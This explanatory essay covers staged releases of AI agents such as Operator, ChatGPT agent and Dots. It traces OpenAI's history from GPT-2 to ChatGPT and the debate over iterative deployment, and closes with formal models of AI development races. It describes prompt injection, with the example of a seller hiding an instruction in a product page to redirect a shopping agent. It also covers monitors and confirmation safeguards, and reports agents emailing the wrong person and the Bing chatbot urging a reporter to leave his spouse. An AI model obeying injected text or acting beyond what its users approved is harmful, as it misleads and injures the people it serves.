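# Releasing AI agents in stages while competing for users

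## What an AI agent is and what it means to release one in stages

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) or the user's accounts. Releasing an agent in stages means gradually adding users, permissions or capabilities. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its first browser agent to a small group of subscribers in January 2025 and did much the same with its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026. Developers say they release agents this way mainly to find failures that tests miss and to give society time to adapt. But Anthropic, Google and Meta also offer agents, so users who have to wait for one company's agent can sign up for another's.

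Definitions of "agent" vary. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses the word for compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and act within an environment. Agents differ in how independently they act. Most are not fully autonomous, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers use the term.

### One task, step by step

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) includes the request "plan and buy ingredients to make Japanese breakfast for four". A chatbot would reply with a menu and a shopping list and leave the shopping to the person, while an agent would also go to the shop's website to buy the ingredients.

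The agent gets there through a loop, which OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) divides into perception, reasoning and action. The model receives a screenshot of the browser, chooses a next step based on current and past screenshots and actions, and then clicks, scrolls or types. The cycle then repeats with a new screenshot. In the grocery case, the first screenshot shows the shop's home page, and the model types "miso paste" into the search box. The second shows the results, and the model clicks on one. The third shows two jars in the basket where the user needs one, and the model can notice and correct the number. The agent turns to the user when the shop requires a password and again before placing the order.

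That check on the result matters because small error rates add up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never catches its mistakes, it will finish a fifty-step task without error only about 60% of the time. Early agents were much more reliable on some tasks than on others. In OpenAI's January 2025 trials, the agent put a grocery list into a to-do app in all ten attempts, but found a townhouse that met a list of requirements in only three of ten.

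The model only proposes the clicks. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes a version of the loop in which the model returns a list of actions, and separate software runs them in order and sends back the new screen. A developer can add a filter, a monitor or a question to the user before the software runs the actions.

### The model, the product and the series

The gap is one reason to distinguish the model from the product. In January 2025, OpenAI's product was called Operator and the model behind it was called Computer-Using Agent. OpenAI trained the model to refuse certain tasks, but other protections belonged to the product: a list of blocked websites, a second model that paused the work if it detected suspicious content on the screen, and a "watch mode" that required the user's supervision on sensitive sites such as email. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on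 Dots agents* (2026) reported that Dots also launched on a separately named model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI already had on the market, and that each dot had a cloud computer. A company can therefore release a much more powerful agent by changing the product around an existing model, and tests of the model alone will not cover those changes.

Staged release applies to a single system. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, places it between keeping a system fully closed and publishing everything, and cites OpenAI's 2019 release of the language model GPT-2 as an example. The time between stages lets developers watch for misuse and study harms. Solaiman found no standard length for this period, but thought substantial research generally needs several weeks, and sometimes years. Dots went from ChatGPT's Pro plan to the cheaper Plus plan in about nine weeks.

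Iterative deployment means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems so that lessons from each shape the next. OpenAI followed Operator with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, adding a research tool and a terminal to Operator's browser. It has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent, and its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, sends users to a successor called ChatGPT Work. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Reslan (2026) discuss iterative deployment as OpenAI's way of testing its models as well as deploying them, and the episode's introduction calls it "at times, controversial". A company can do iterative deployment or release a single agent in stages without doing both. For example, it could release ten agents in a row, each to everybody on the first day.

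### Five ways to hold an agent back

A developer can limit who gets the agent, which actions it may take, which accounts it can reach, how long it runs unattended and when it must ask for confirmation.

The first limit, on who can use the agent, is the most visible. Operator went to Pro subscribers in the United States. Dots are for adults only, and reached Europe late because regulatory approvals took extra time. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, Dots were off by default for large organisations until November 18, 2026, unless an administrator turned them on. Since then they have been on by default, and an administrator has to turn them off.

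Limits on what an agent can do are easier to overlook. Operator declined banking transactions. ChatGPT agent launched with its memory of past conversations turned off and with a terminal that could fetch only images and certain datasets. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a published report on the product's tests, risks and safeguards, that it "may revisit" both of ChatGPT agent's restrictions.

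An agent without any logins can compare the price of rice at three shops but cannot see the user's past orders or saved address. OpenAI offered such a "logged-out mode" in its browser, Atlas. Dots now have much more access. Since December 2, 2026, they can sign in to websites with saved passwords, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). The user approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. OpenAI says the model never sees the password when the user uses the password manager 1Password. This protects the password but does not limit what the dot can do inside the account.

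Agents' running times have grown quickly. OpenAI said ChatGPT agent usually finished a task within 5 to 30 minutes. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* reports that ChatGPT Work can repeat a job on a schedule or start one when an event occurs. Dots keep working between conversations. Some of the growth comes from users letting agents run longer. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the longest unattended runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thought existing models could handle more autonomy than users were giving them.

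Whether an agent must ask for confirmation can depend on the user's settings or on where a job started. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings: ask before everything, read freely but ask before changing anything, take low-risk actions without asking, or take all supported actions without asking. Users can choose a different setting for each connected account. In *Use Grok Bot*, from xAI, the maker of the Grok models, the rules depend on where the job started. An email that the user requests in chat can go out after an automatic review, while an email arising from background work stays a draft until the user presses Send. Approval requests from background jobs expire after 30 minutes without an answer.

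Feng and colleagues distinguish agency, which depends on the tools an agent has, from autonomy, the extent to which its design lets it operate without the user. Limits on actions and accounts restrict agency, while limits on running time and rules on confirmation restrict autonomy. Agency and autonomy are both design decisions, and a very capable agent can have little of either. But confirmation works only if somebody reads the prompt, and Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often than new ones.

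### The order of stages, and the evidence for moving up

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out different safeguards for each point in a model's life: sealed-off test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment (use by the developer's own staff and systems), and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale once outsiders have access. An agent usually goes through five stages.

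| Stage | Who has the agent | What could justify the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Few consequential mistakes on sample tasks, and monitors that catch them |
| Outside testers | Security firms and independent assessors | The attacks they found no longer work |
| Research preview | A limited group, told that the product is unfinished | Failure rates in real use no worse than in tests |
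| Paid tiers | Subscribers, by plan and region | Rates that hold up among less expert users with more accounts connected |
| Everyone | Free users as well | (Permissions can still widen) |

Some outside testing is now more formal. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors of the company's safeguards and monitoring and its models' alignment. The order of the stages is only a custom, however. ChatGPT Work was open to free accounts through the desktop app from its launch in July 2026, and Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* reported that OpenAI expected to complete the rollout within 24 hours.

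The same failure rate can be acceptable at one stage of a release and too high for the next, because more users means more mistakes. In one early OpenAI test of 100 sample tasks, Operator made a consequential mistake 13% of the time, and safeguards then cut that rate by about 90%, Sherwood News reported. That leaves roughly 1.3 mistakes per hundred tasks. Someone who gives the agent one task a day would encounter a mistake about every eleven weeks, which may be tolerable in a research preview. With 100,000 such users, there would be about 1,300 mistakes a day.

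Rare failures are harder to detect because small tests usually miss them. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on eight tasks with a high risk of leaking sensitive data, and it passed all eight. An agent that failed 30% of such tasks would still pass eight in a row about 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 tasks, a developer needs about 30,000 tasks without one. The best statistical argument for a limited release is that only real use is likely to supply that many varied tasks. This is also a reason to collect and publish the results.

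The evidence may also support granting some permissions before others. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have (an underestimate, according to OpenAI), but in 100% of the tests that involved completing a financial transaction. Based on these results, a developer might allow purchases with approval before allowing unsupervised file editing.

Ideally, a developer would justify moving a product up a stage with a safety case, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk. That document is about training, and it treats full safety cases as an aspiration. OpenAI gave more ordinary reasons for the Dots schedule. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that Dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited start would help OpenAI and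 its users learn how people use them. When Plus subscribers got access, OpenAI credited improvements in efficiency. A product can therefore move up a stage because it has become cheaper to run, not necessarily because of a finding about safety.

### Prompt injection and the price of a wrong action

Attackers look for whatever works and then repeat it, so the failures they cause don't occur at the steady rate this arithmetic assumes. Prompt injection is an attack in which text in a web page, email or file makes an agent follow an outsider's instructions. For example, a rice seller could add a line to its product description telling any AI to choose its brand whatever the shopper asked for. A shopping agent has to read the page to do its job, and if it treats the line as an instruction, the user gets the wrong rice. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes the same trick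 in an apartment listing, and adds that the risk grows as AI systems gain access to sensitive data and take on longer tasks.

Nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation, called it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026. CyberScoop reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that such attacks may never be fully mitigated. OpenAI says the protections in Dots reduce the risk but don't remove it.

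With a chatbot, injected text can at worst produce a bad answer. A person still has to act on it, and may well do so, but has a chance to doubt it first. An agent can send the email or pay the bill before anyone looks, whether because of injected text or its own mistakes. In the early Operator test, these mistakes included emailing the wrong person and setting the wrong date for a reminder to take medication. Others were nuisances that the user could easily reverse. The important distinction is how easily a mistake can be reversed. A user can remove a wrong item from the basket with a click, but has to send it back once it has been delivered, and cannot unsend a bank statement at all. A developer that hosts an agent on its own computers can withdraw the agent within minutes, but it cannot undo what the agent has already done.

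### Market share and the cost of leaving

The fear of losing the market weighs against these reasons for waiting. An agent's market can be measured by users, revenue or usage, which need not move together. Counting users is simplest, but someone who set up a dot once and forgot it counts the same as someone who gives it ten jobs a day. Plus subscribers get Dots at no extra cost, so the number of users can jump while revenue stays flat. Agents could also earn money in new ways. The Guardian's *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers* (2025) mentioned Altman's idea of a 2% fee on sales, under which a few frequent shoppers would bring in more than many idle accounts. As for usage, Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. But hours are a doubtful measure for an always-on agent, which may run all night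 while its owner sleeps.

A lead on any of these measures is worth more if users find it hard to leave, and they might for three reasons. First, a user who has linked email, calendar and shops, and chosen permissions for each, would have to do it again elsewhere. Second, the agent stores its user's preferences. A dot starts with what ChatGPT remembers about its user and learns how that person likes to work, and users can add Custom Rules, which OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes. Third, and probably most important, businesses integrate the agent into their work. OpenAI has separate controls for the availability of a plugin, access to an app, the permissions of each role and the authorisation of the outside account, and a firm that moved to a rival would have to set them all up again. Ortiz thinks OpenAI is giving businesses a free period in the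 hope that they become "hooked".

Switching agents could turn out to be easy. Passwords kept in 1Password do not belong to OpenAI, an agent that works by looking at the screen needs no special connection to each website, and a person can run two agents side by side. Ortiz set up a dot with hardly any effort, and a rival's agent might be as easy to start. The set-up pages show what a user would have to redo, but a count of how many users stay would be stronger evidence of how hard it is to switch.

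If switching agents is hard for users, developers have a competitive reason to be less cautious. OpenAI kept memory out of ChatGPT agent at launch because an injected instruction might have extracted its contents, whereas Dots start with that memory. Saved logins and workplace data also make an agent both more dangerous if hijacked and harder to replace. A developer that withholds these permissions for safety therefore delays when its users would find it inconvenient to leave.

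## 2019 to 2023: how OpenAI came to release in stages, and the argument for it

OpenAI first released a system in stages in 2019. The system, GPT-2, was a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and it could only write text. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, February 14, 2019) reported that GPT-2 wrote reasonable passages about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, did worse on technical ones, and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI still feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and published one about a twelfth of that size.

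The February announcement gave no schedule for releasing the larger versions. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, wrote that it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. The company first spoke of a "staged release" in May, and MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of the company's earlier stance.

### Four sizes of GPT-2 in nine months

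Each stage of the GPT-2 release was a different, larger model. (OpenAI at first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million.)

| 2019 | Size published | What OpenAI had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Its own samples, and guesses about misuse |
| May | 355 million | Signs that many others could already train a model this good |
| August | 774 million | Early tests of how credible the text was and how well software detected it |
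| November | 1.5 billion | Credibility scores by size, tests of extremist use, no strong evidence of misuse |

OpenAI published the weights of each GPT-2 model, the file of parameter values that lets anyone run the model on their own computer, and it could not take them back afterward. A developer that hosts an agent can return to fewer users if something goes wrong, but OpenAI could only decide whether to release the next model. Any evidence that might change its mind therefore had to emerge between releases.

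OpenAI enlisted four research groups to study the two largest GPT-2 models. Cornell University tested whether the text fooled people, the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists might use it, and the University of Oregon studied its biases. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect the text after someone had trained the model further. In one of Cornell's groups of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of the better samples, as a disinformation team would, so the 72% reflects that selection as well as the model's writing.

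By November Cornell also had credibility scores out of 10: 6.07 for the model with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for the one with 774 million and 6.91 for the full model. The last increase was small, which made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full model. But the Middlebury group trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions and got usable propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's texts. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, and one text in a hundred came from a machine, then out of 10,000 texts it would flag 95 machine texts and 495 human ones, so more than four in five flagged texts would be human. OpenAI thought a working detector would need an accuracy of at least 99.9%.

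None of this visibly changed the timetable. In August OpenAI had warned that a partner's findings or misuse of the latest model might stop the final release, without saying how much misuse would be enough. In November it went ahead, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and conceding that it could not know of every threat. People were running the published models on their own computers, where OpenAI couldn't watch them. Other developers had released larger models since August, but OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its plan to give the field a test case of a full staged release.

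Releasing GPT-2 in stages could not delay what others had already done. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. But a release policy can slow other developers as well as hurry them, and some copied OpenAI's caution. The AI company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington took similar staged approaches, and the startup AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own text generator.

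OpenAI also chose its own research partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large general-purpose models, proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, partly because outside auditors may fear losing that access if they share unflattering results. Staged release can also fail because a model's weights are a file that can leak. Solaiman recounts that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

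### GPT-3: access that OpenAI could withdraw

OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private and sold access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and get text back (OpenAI, 2020). The company gave three reasons. The first was that sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work. The others were that few organisations could afford to run such large models themselves, and that OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing or ending a customer's access.

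OpenAI now staged its releases by limiting who could use a model and for what. The API began as a private beta, and developers had to apply for access. Before an application could go live, OpenAI reviewed how risky and open-ended it was and who would use it. OpenAI considered tools that produced large amounts of text on any subject especially easy to misuse. It recommended constraints such as a human in the loop, limits on who could use an application, and active monitoring, all of which its agents later had too. In September 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in its own products. In November 2021, OpenAI ended the API's waiting list and said progress on safeguards had made this possible (OpenAI, 2021).

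OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives the best early evidence that a developer learns from real use. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation. It capped the length of GPT-3's output because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study later indicated that the cap had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts boosting misleading content were the greater danger. Meanwhile, it stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

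The academic benchmarks OpenAI used also often missed the risks it saw in practice, sometimes because they used multiple-choice questions while customers asked for free-form text. The company admitted it had been slow to deal with some misuse for which it had no clear policy.

OpenAI also reported that developers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, a set of models it had trained to follow instructions as part of its alignment research, so safety work could improve sales. It didn't expect this always to be true, since more powerful systems would take longer to evaluate, which would delay profits. OpenAI didn't break down misuse by type or give rates, so an outsider can't tell how much it learned from starting small and how much from monitoring whoever had access.

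### ChatGPT: a preview for everyone

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 as a free research preview and called it "the latest step" in its iterative deployment (OpenAI, 2022). Research previews usually go to a limited group, but this one was open to the public. OpenAI asked users to report harmful answers and content filter errors, and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits. According to Capital Brief, OpenAI wanted to "drip feed" awareness of how advanced AI had become and collect data on how people used it.

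OpenAI underestimated the demand for ChatGPT. Employees bet on how many users it would have in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023). ChatGPT reached a million users within five days and, according to Capital Brief, 100 million within two months. The Atlantic also reported that many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had launched. This is hard to reconcile with a release planned chiefly as a safety experiment.

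Competition affected the timing. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes account in which OpenAI shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to work on specialised alternatives. It returned to the chatbot in November, after the alternatives had failed to catch on inside the company and tools like Stable Diffusion had set off a boom in AI. *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, an Atlantic article, reports that some employees were nervous about rushing out an unfinished product, but that Altman went ahead, hoping to beat a competitor and to see how ordinary people would use it. Only a week earlier, Meta had quickly taken its Galactica bot offline because it produced inaccurate information, as an OpenAI employee recalled in Business Insider.

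Google responded with a chatbot called Bard, now Gemini, and Microsoft added one to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft was also OpenAI's licensee and had put billions of dollars into the company, according to Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT*. The Bing chatbot soon told a New York Times reporter to leave his spouse. OpenAI could still study ChatGPT's failures, but by then the public was also dealing with failures in a product OpenAI did not run.

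The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, calls ChatGPT a "starting gun" for interest in language models, their use and spending on them. Any developer that releases a product to learn from it also shows its rivals that customers exist, an effect that researchers have tried to capture in formal models of technology races. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that could make the company significantly change its deployment plans. Its *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) called for global governance of AI so that "no one cuts corners to get ahead".

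### November 2023: direct actions, but no high-level planning

At its first developer conference, in November 2023, OpenAI applied the same approach to software that can take actions. It introduced GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that could connect to outside services. In one demonstration, a GPT found a conflict in an employee's calendar and sent a message about it on Slack. *Generative AI as Development Platform* reports that Altman told the audience that "gradual iterative deployment is the best way to address safety challenges of AI".

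Afterwards a journalist asked Altman which actions OpenAI was comfortable letting its model take on the internet. According to the paraphrase in Platformer's *How OpenAI is building a path toward AI agents*, he said that clear, direct actions were acceptable and anything that involved high-level planning was not. Under that rule, sending the Slack message was acceptable, but working out how to rearrange a whole week, and whose meeting to cancel, presumably was not. The distinction makes sense as a precaution, because a system that chooses its own intermediate steps has more chances to choose a harmful one.

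The line was unclear from the start, however. On the same day, OpenAI gave developers tools for building applications that reason about a task and carry out a sequence of actions. Altman's reported answer also did not include a test for when planning had become safe enough. Fourteen months later, OpenAI released Operator, which worked out its own steps on other companies' websites.

The Hill's opinion piece *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* argued that "gradual iterative deployment" meant little as an answer to AI's safety problems. The phrase doesn't specify how large a step may be or which results would prevent the next one. Aleksander Madry of OpenAI was a little more specific in a statement to the US Senate, describing careful deployment of "successively more powerful AI systems" so that the company could learn from the risks and misuse it observed. In Stanford eCorner's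 *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024), Altman told students that a major update every couple of years was too coarse. He thought more capable models would need smaller steps and closer observation of how people use them, but said it was "not super obvious to us yet how to do that".

### The argument and its five premises

OpenAI's fullest explanation of why it releases in stages is *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans) to arrive in one sudden jump. In that case, ordinary use of today's systems would teach developers little about AGI, and they could only practise for it by treating weak systems with "outsized caution", as OpenAI says it did with GPT-2. OpenAI now sees AGI as one point in a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. On this view,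 developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

For that conclusion to follow, five things have to be true:

1. Laboratory tests miss failures that real use reveals.
2. Today's system resembles the next one closely enough for the lessons to carry over.
3. People can recover from each failure.
4. Society adapts between one step and the next.
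5. The developer applies the lessons before the next release.

They are not equally important. The developer would still learn something if society failed to adapt, but a single irreversible failure could outweigh everything learned from other failures.

### Do laboratory tests miss failures?

OpenAI's experience with the API supports this premise well. Although OpenAI had studied misuse for years before GPT-3, it focused too much on the wrong threat and chose a safeguard that hardly worked. Customers also found uses for the API that OpenAI's researchers had not thought of.

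Critics answer that the public should not be the testers. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, that gradual rollouts may expose people to harmful behaviour before the developer has fully mitigated it. A small first stage limits how many people that affects, but the case for staged release does not excuse failures that a laboratory could have found. Laboratory tests find many failures. OpenAI's early test of Operator, for example, covered only 100 tasks and still found emails sent to the wrong person. Real use can therefore supplement testing but is a poor replacement for it. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought it strange for OpenAI to rely less on theory when it could use every tool available.

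Releasing in stages also reveals mistakes better than misuse, because users complain when an agent buys the wrong rice, while people who misuse a model try to hide it. In 2022, OpenAI asked what kinds of incidents it might still be failing to detect.

### Does today's system resemble the next?

Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for current systems, with proper precautions, but not the assumption that progress is continuous. He lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research agent Deep Research as plausible examples of past jumps. He worries more about a future jump in which new abilities both make failures more dangerous and stop safety methods from working. Years of small, manageable failures would give little warning of such a jump. Trager told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes, and that some of OpenAI's systems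 might differ a lot from their predecessors.

*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, objects to the word "continuous". The response, which represents its author's views and not those of the whole institute, points out that continuous progress follows the existing trend but can still be very fast. OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ more from today's than today's differs from the 1500s, and expects the transformation to start within a few years. The response takes this to mean centuries of change in a few years. OpenAI didn't say when the transformation would end, so that reading goes somewhat beyond the text. The objection doesn't depend on it, though, because even a predictable trend leaves little time to learn if it is steep enough.

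OpenAI's best answer is that resemblance between releases is a matter of degree. It called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive", and a developer can make each release more like the last by taking smaller steps, as Altman proposed at Stanford. With agents, the size of a step depends on the agent's permissions as well as the model. Monitoring and human approval carried over from the API to agents. But OpenAI could not have learned from its experience with spam how often an agent would set the wrong date for a medication reminder.

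### Can people recover from each failure?

OpenAI can end a customer's access to its API, which it could not do with GPT-2 once the weights were published. Mowshowitz therefore thinks developers who keep control of a model can responsibly deploy it more aggressively than those who publish it. Ending access cannot undo earlier damage, but with today's personal agents that damage is usually limited to one person or firm.

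The MIRI author argues that scientific honour does not oblige anyone to run an experiment that is likely to kill everyone, and that existing evidence can be reason enough to refuse. More intelligent beings tend to have an advantage over less intelligent ones, and many large animals died out around the time humans reached their regions. This argument will not persuade people who think superintelligence poses no such danger, but OpenAI is poorly placed to dismiss it because the company wrote in 2023 that it would operate as if the risks were existential.

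Even a small risk adds up over a series of releases. If each release had an independent 1% chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 20 releases would be about 18%. Splitting every release into two smaller ones would reduce the total risk only if each smaller release carried less than half the risk of the original. Learning from failures might lower the risk that much, and OpenAI is counting on this, but small steps alone don't guarantee it.

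OpenAI allowed for stopping in its 2025 statement. It wrote that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies the model had developed. Mowshowitz similarly approves of iterative deployment only where the developer also uses it to work out when to stop. But the developer would have to recognise an irreversible danger before releasing the model. That means relying on laboratory tests, and the case for learning from deployment starts from the claim that such tests miss things. Holding a model back also doesn't remove all risk, because models can fail during internal use, as happened in July 2026.

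### Does society adapt between steps?

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, which gave researchers time to study how to detect its output and other developers time to discuss what they should publish. ChatGPT let people try the technology themselves, and OpenAI argued in 2023 that first-hand experience of its tools had helped bring people into the debate about AI. This is plausible, because it is easier to form an opinion about a chatbot after using one.

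But people can adopt a product much faster than institutions can adapt to it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, which was too little time for schools and legislatures to do much. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a release takes weeks, months or sometimes years, which fits GPT-2's schedule far better than ChatGPT's. Once Google and Microsoft had joined in, OpenAI could delay its own next model but could not control when the public got the next system, which would come from whichever developer released first. Mowshowitz adds that a habit of releasing models the moment they are ready sets a precedent that affects other developers' decisions too.

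### Do the lessons arrive in time?

OpenAI said that experience with GPT-3 and the programming model Codex had informed ChatGPT's safeguards, and that training on human feedback had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful answers.

GPT-4's timeline supports the argument for staged release less well. OpenAI released the model in March 2023, after more than six months of safety work on the finished model. GPT-4 must therefore have completed its training by September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's launch. ChatGPT's users could influence GPT-4's safeguards during the three or four months that remained, but not its original training. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, but did not separate the effect of lessons from users from the effect of its laboratory work. When a developer trains the next model before releasing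 the current one, many lessons from users will come too late for the next model's training. Developers can apply some lessons about agents sooner, because they can change a confirmation rule or block a website without training anything.

### GPT-2's history and the burden of proof

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, worked on the GPT-2 release. He praised most of the 2025 statement but objected to its account of the history. In posts that Nolan reported, he wrote that GPT-2's release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and that OpenAI had released the model incrementally, sharing lessons at each step. He said none of this rested on the idea that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump.

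The documents mostly support Brundage. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI justified the decision by the risk of deceptive, biased or abusive text and did not mention a sudden jump to AGI. OpenAI (2024) gave much the same account in a comment to a US government agency, writing that it had been unsure about misuse, chose a staged release, saw no significant misuse, and then felt confident enough to publish the full weights. In OpenAI's favour, the February decision was at first a refusal to publish, and the stages came later. The lack of observed misuse does not show that the caution was a mistake. As Mowshowitz argues, the concerns look silly only in hindsight, and nobody knew in February 2019 what the full model would do.

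Brundage cared about the history because of what OpenAI might conclude from it. He saw a burden of proof taking shape under which concerns are treated as alarmist and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger can stop a release. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". The MIRI author argues instead that a company that says it is building something that could cause human extinction must show that it won't.

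It seems more sensible to let the burden of proof depend on whether people could recover from a failure than to put it always on developers or always on critics. A developer who had to prove a shopping agent harmless before anyone used it could never release it, because some failures appear only in use. Critics who had to prove that a system was about to cause a catastrophe would often succeed too late. A small trial of an agent that drafts emails needs modest evidence, but the developer of an agent that could do lasting damage on a large scale should first make a strong case that it is safe. Commercial pressure is a reason to write such a rule down in advance. Mowshowitz thinks the case for iterative deployment is primarily a business one, and that the safety case supports it for now essentially by coincidence.

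By 2024 OpenAI had a written policy, the Preparedness Framework, that rated risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Under it, OpenAI committed not to deploy a system rated High or Critical unless safeguards brought the risk down to Medium. It had set no such threshold for the GPT-2 release. But the framework covered only catastrophic risks, so it would not have applied to an agent that kept emailing the wrong person.

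## How a rival's launch changes the best time to release

Another month of testing reveals more of an agent's faults, but a rival may launch during that month. Researchers study this trade-off with formal models, in which they describe each developer by a few numbers and calculate its best choice. The models show which features of a market increase what a developer loses by being cautious, and how small a change can reverse its best choice, but they are too simple to use for setting a launch date.

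### A race with one winner

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

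Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, or enmity, measures how much the team minds losing. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its precautions by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so the cut gains it εse/μ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With n equally matched teams that happens 1/n of the time, so the cut costs ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at s = μ/(en). (If that exceeds 1, they take full precautions.)

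Adding teams reduces safety under this formula. Each team is less likely to win, so it expects less harm from its own carelessness, while its gain from a small cut in safety stays the same.

Knowledge changes the result as well. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak and relies on skill if it is strong. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A close second therefore pushes the leader to cut precautions. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

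| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance is always safest in this model, and called the harm from knowing more an information hazard. Extra teams increase the danger except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, extra teams reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

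Agent developers publish benchmark scores and watch each other's launches, so they are closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top. The model fits them poorly in other ways, because it has one race, one prize and one possible disaster, whereas these companies compete release after release and share the customers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a version closer to their situation. In every round, teams choose whether to follow safety precautions and divide a fixed market benefit in proportion to their speed. The risk of a setback grows with the number of times the winner skipped precautions. A team that skips precautions earns more in every round, even if it never wins the race.

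### When both sides would prefer to be careful

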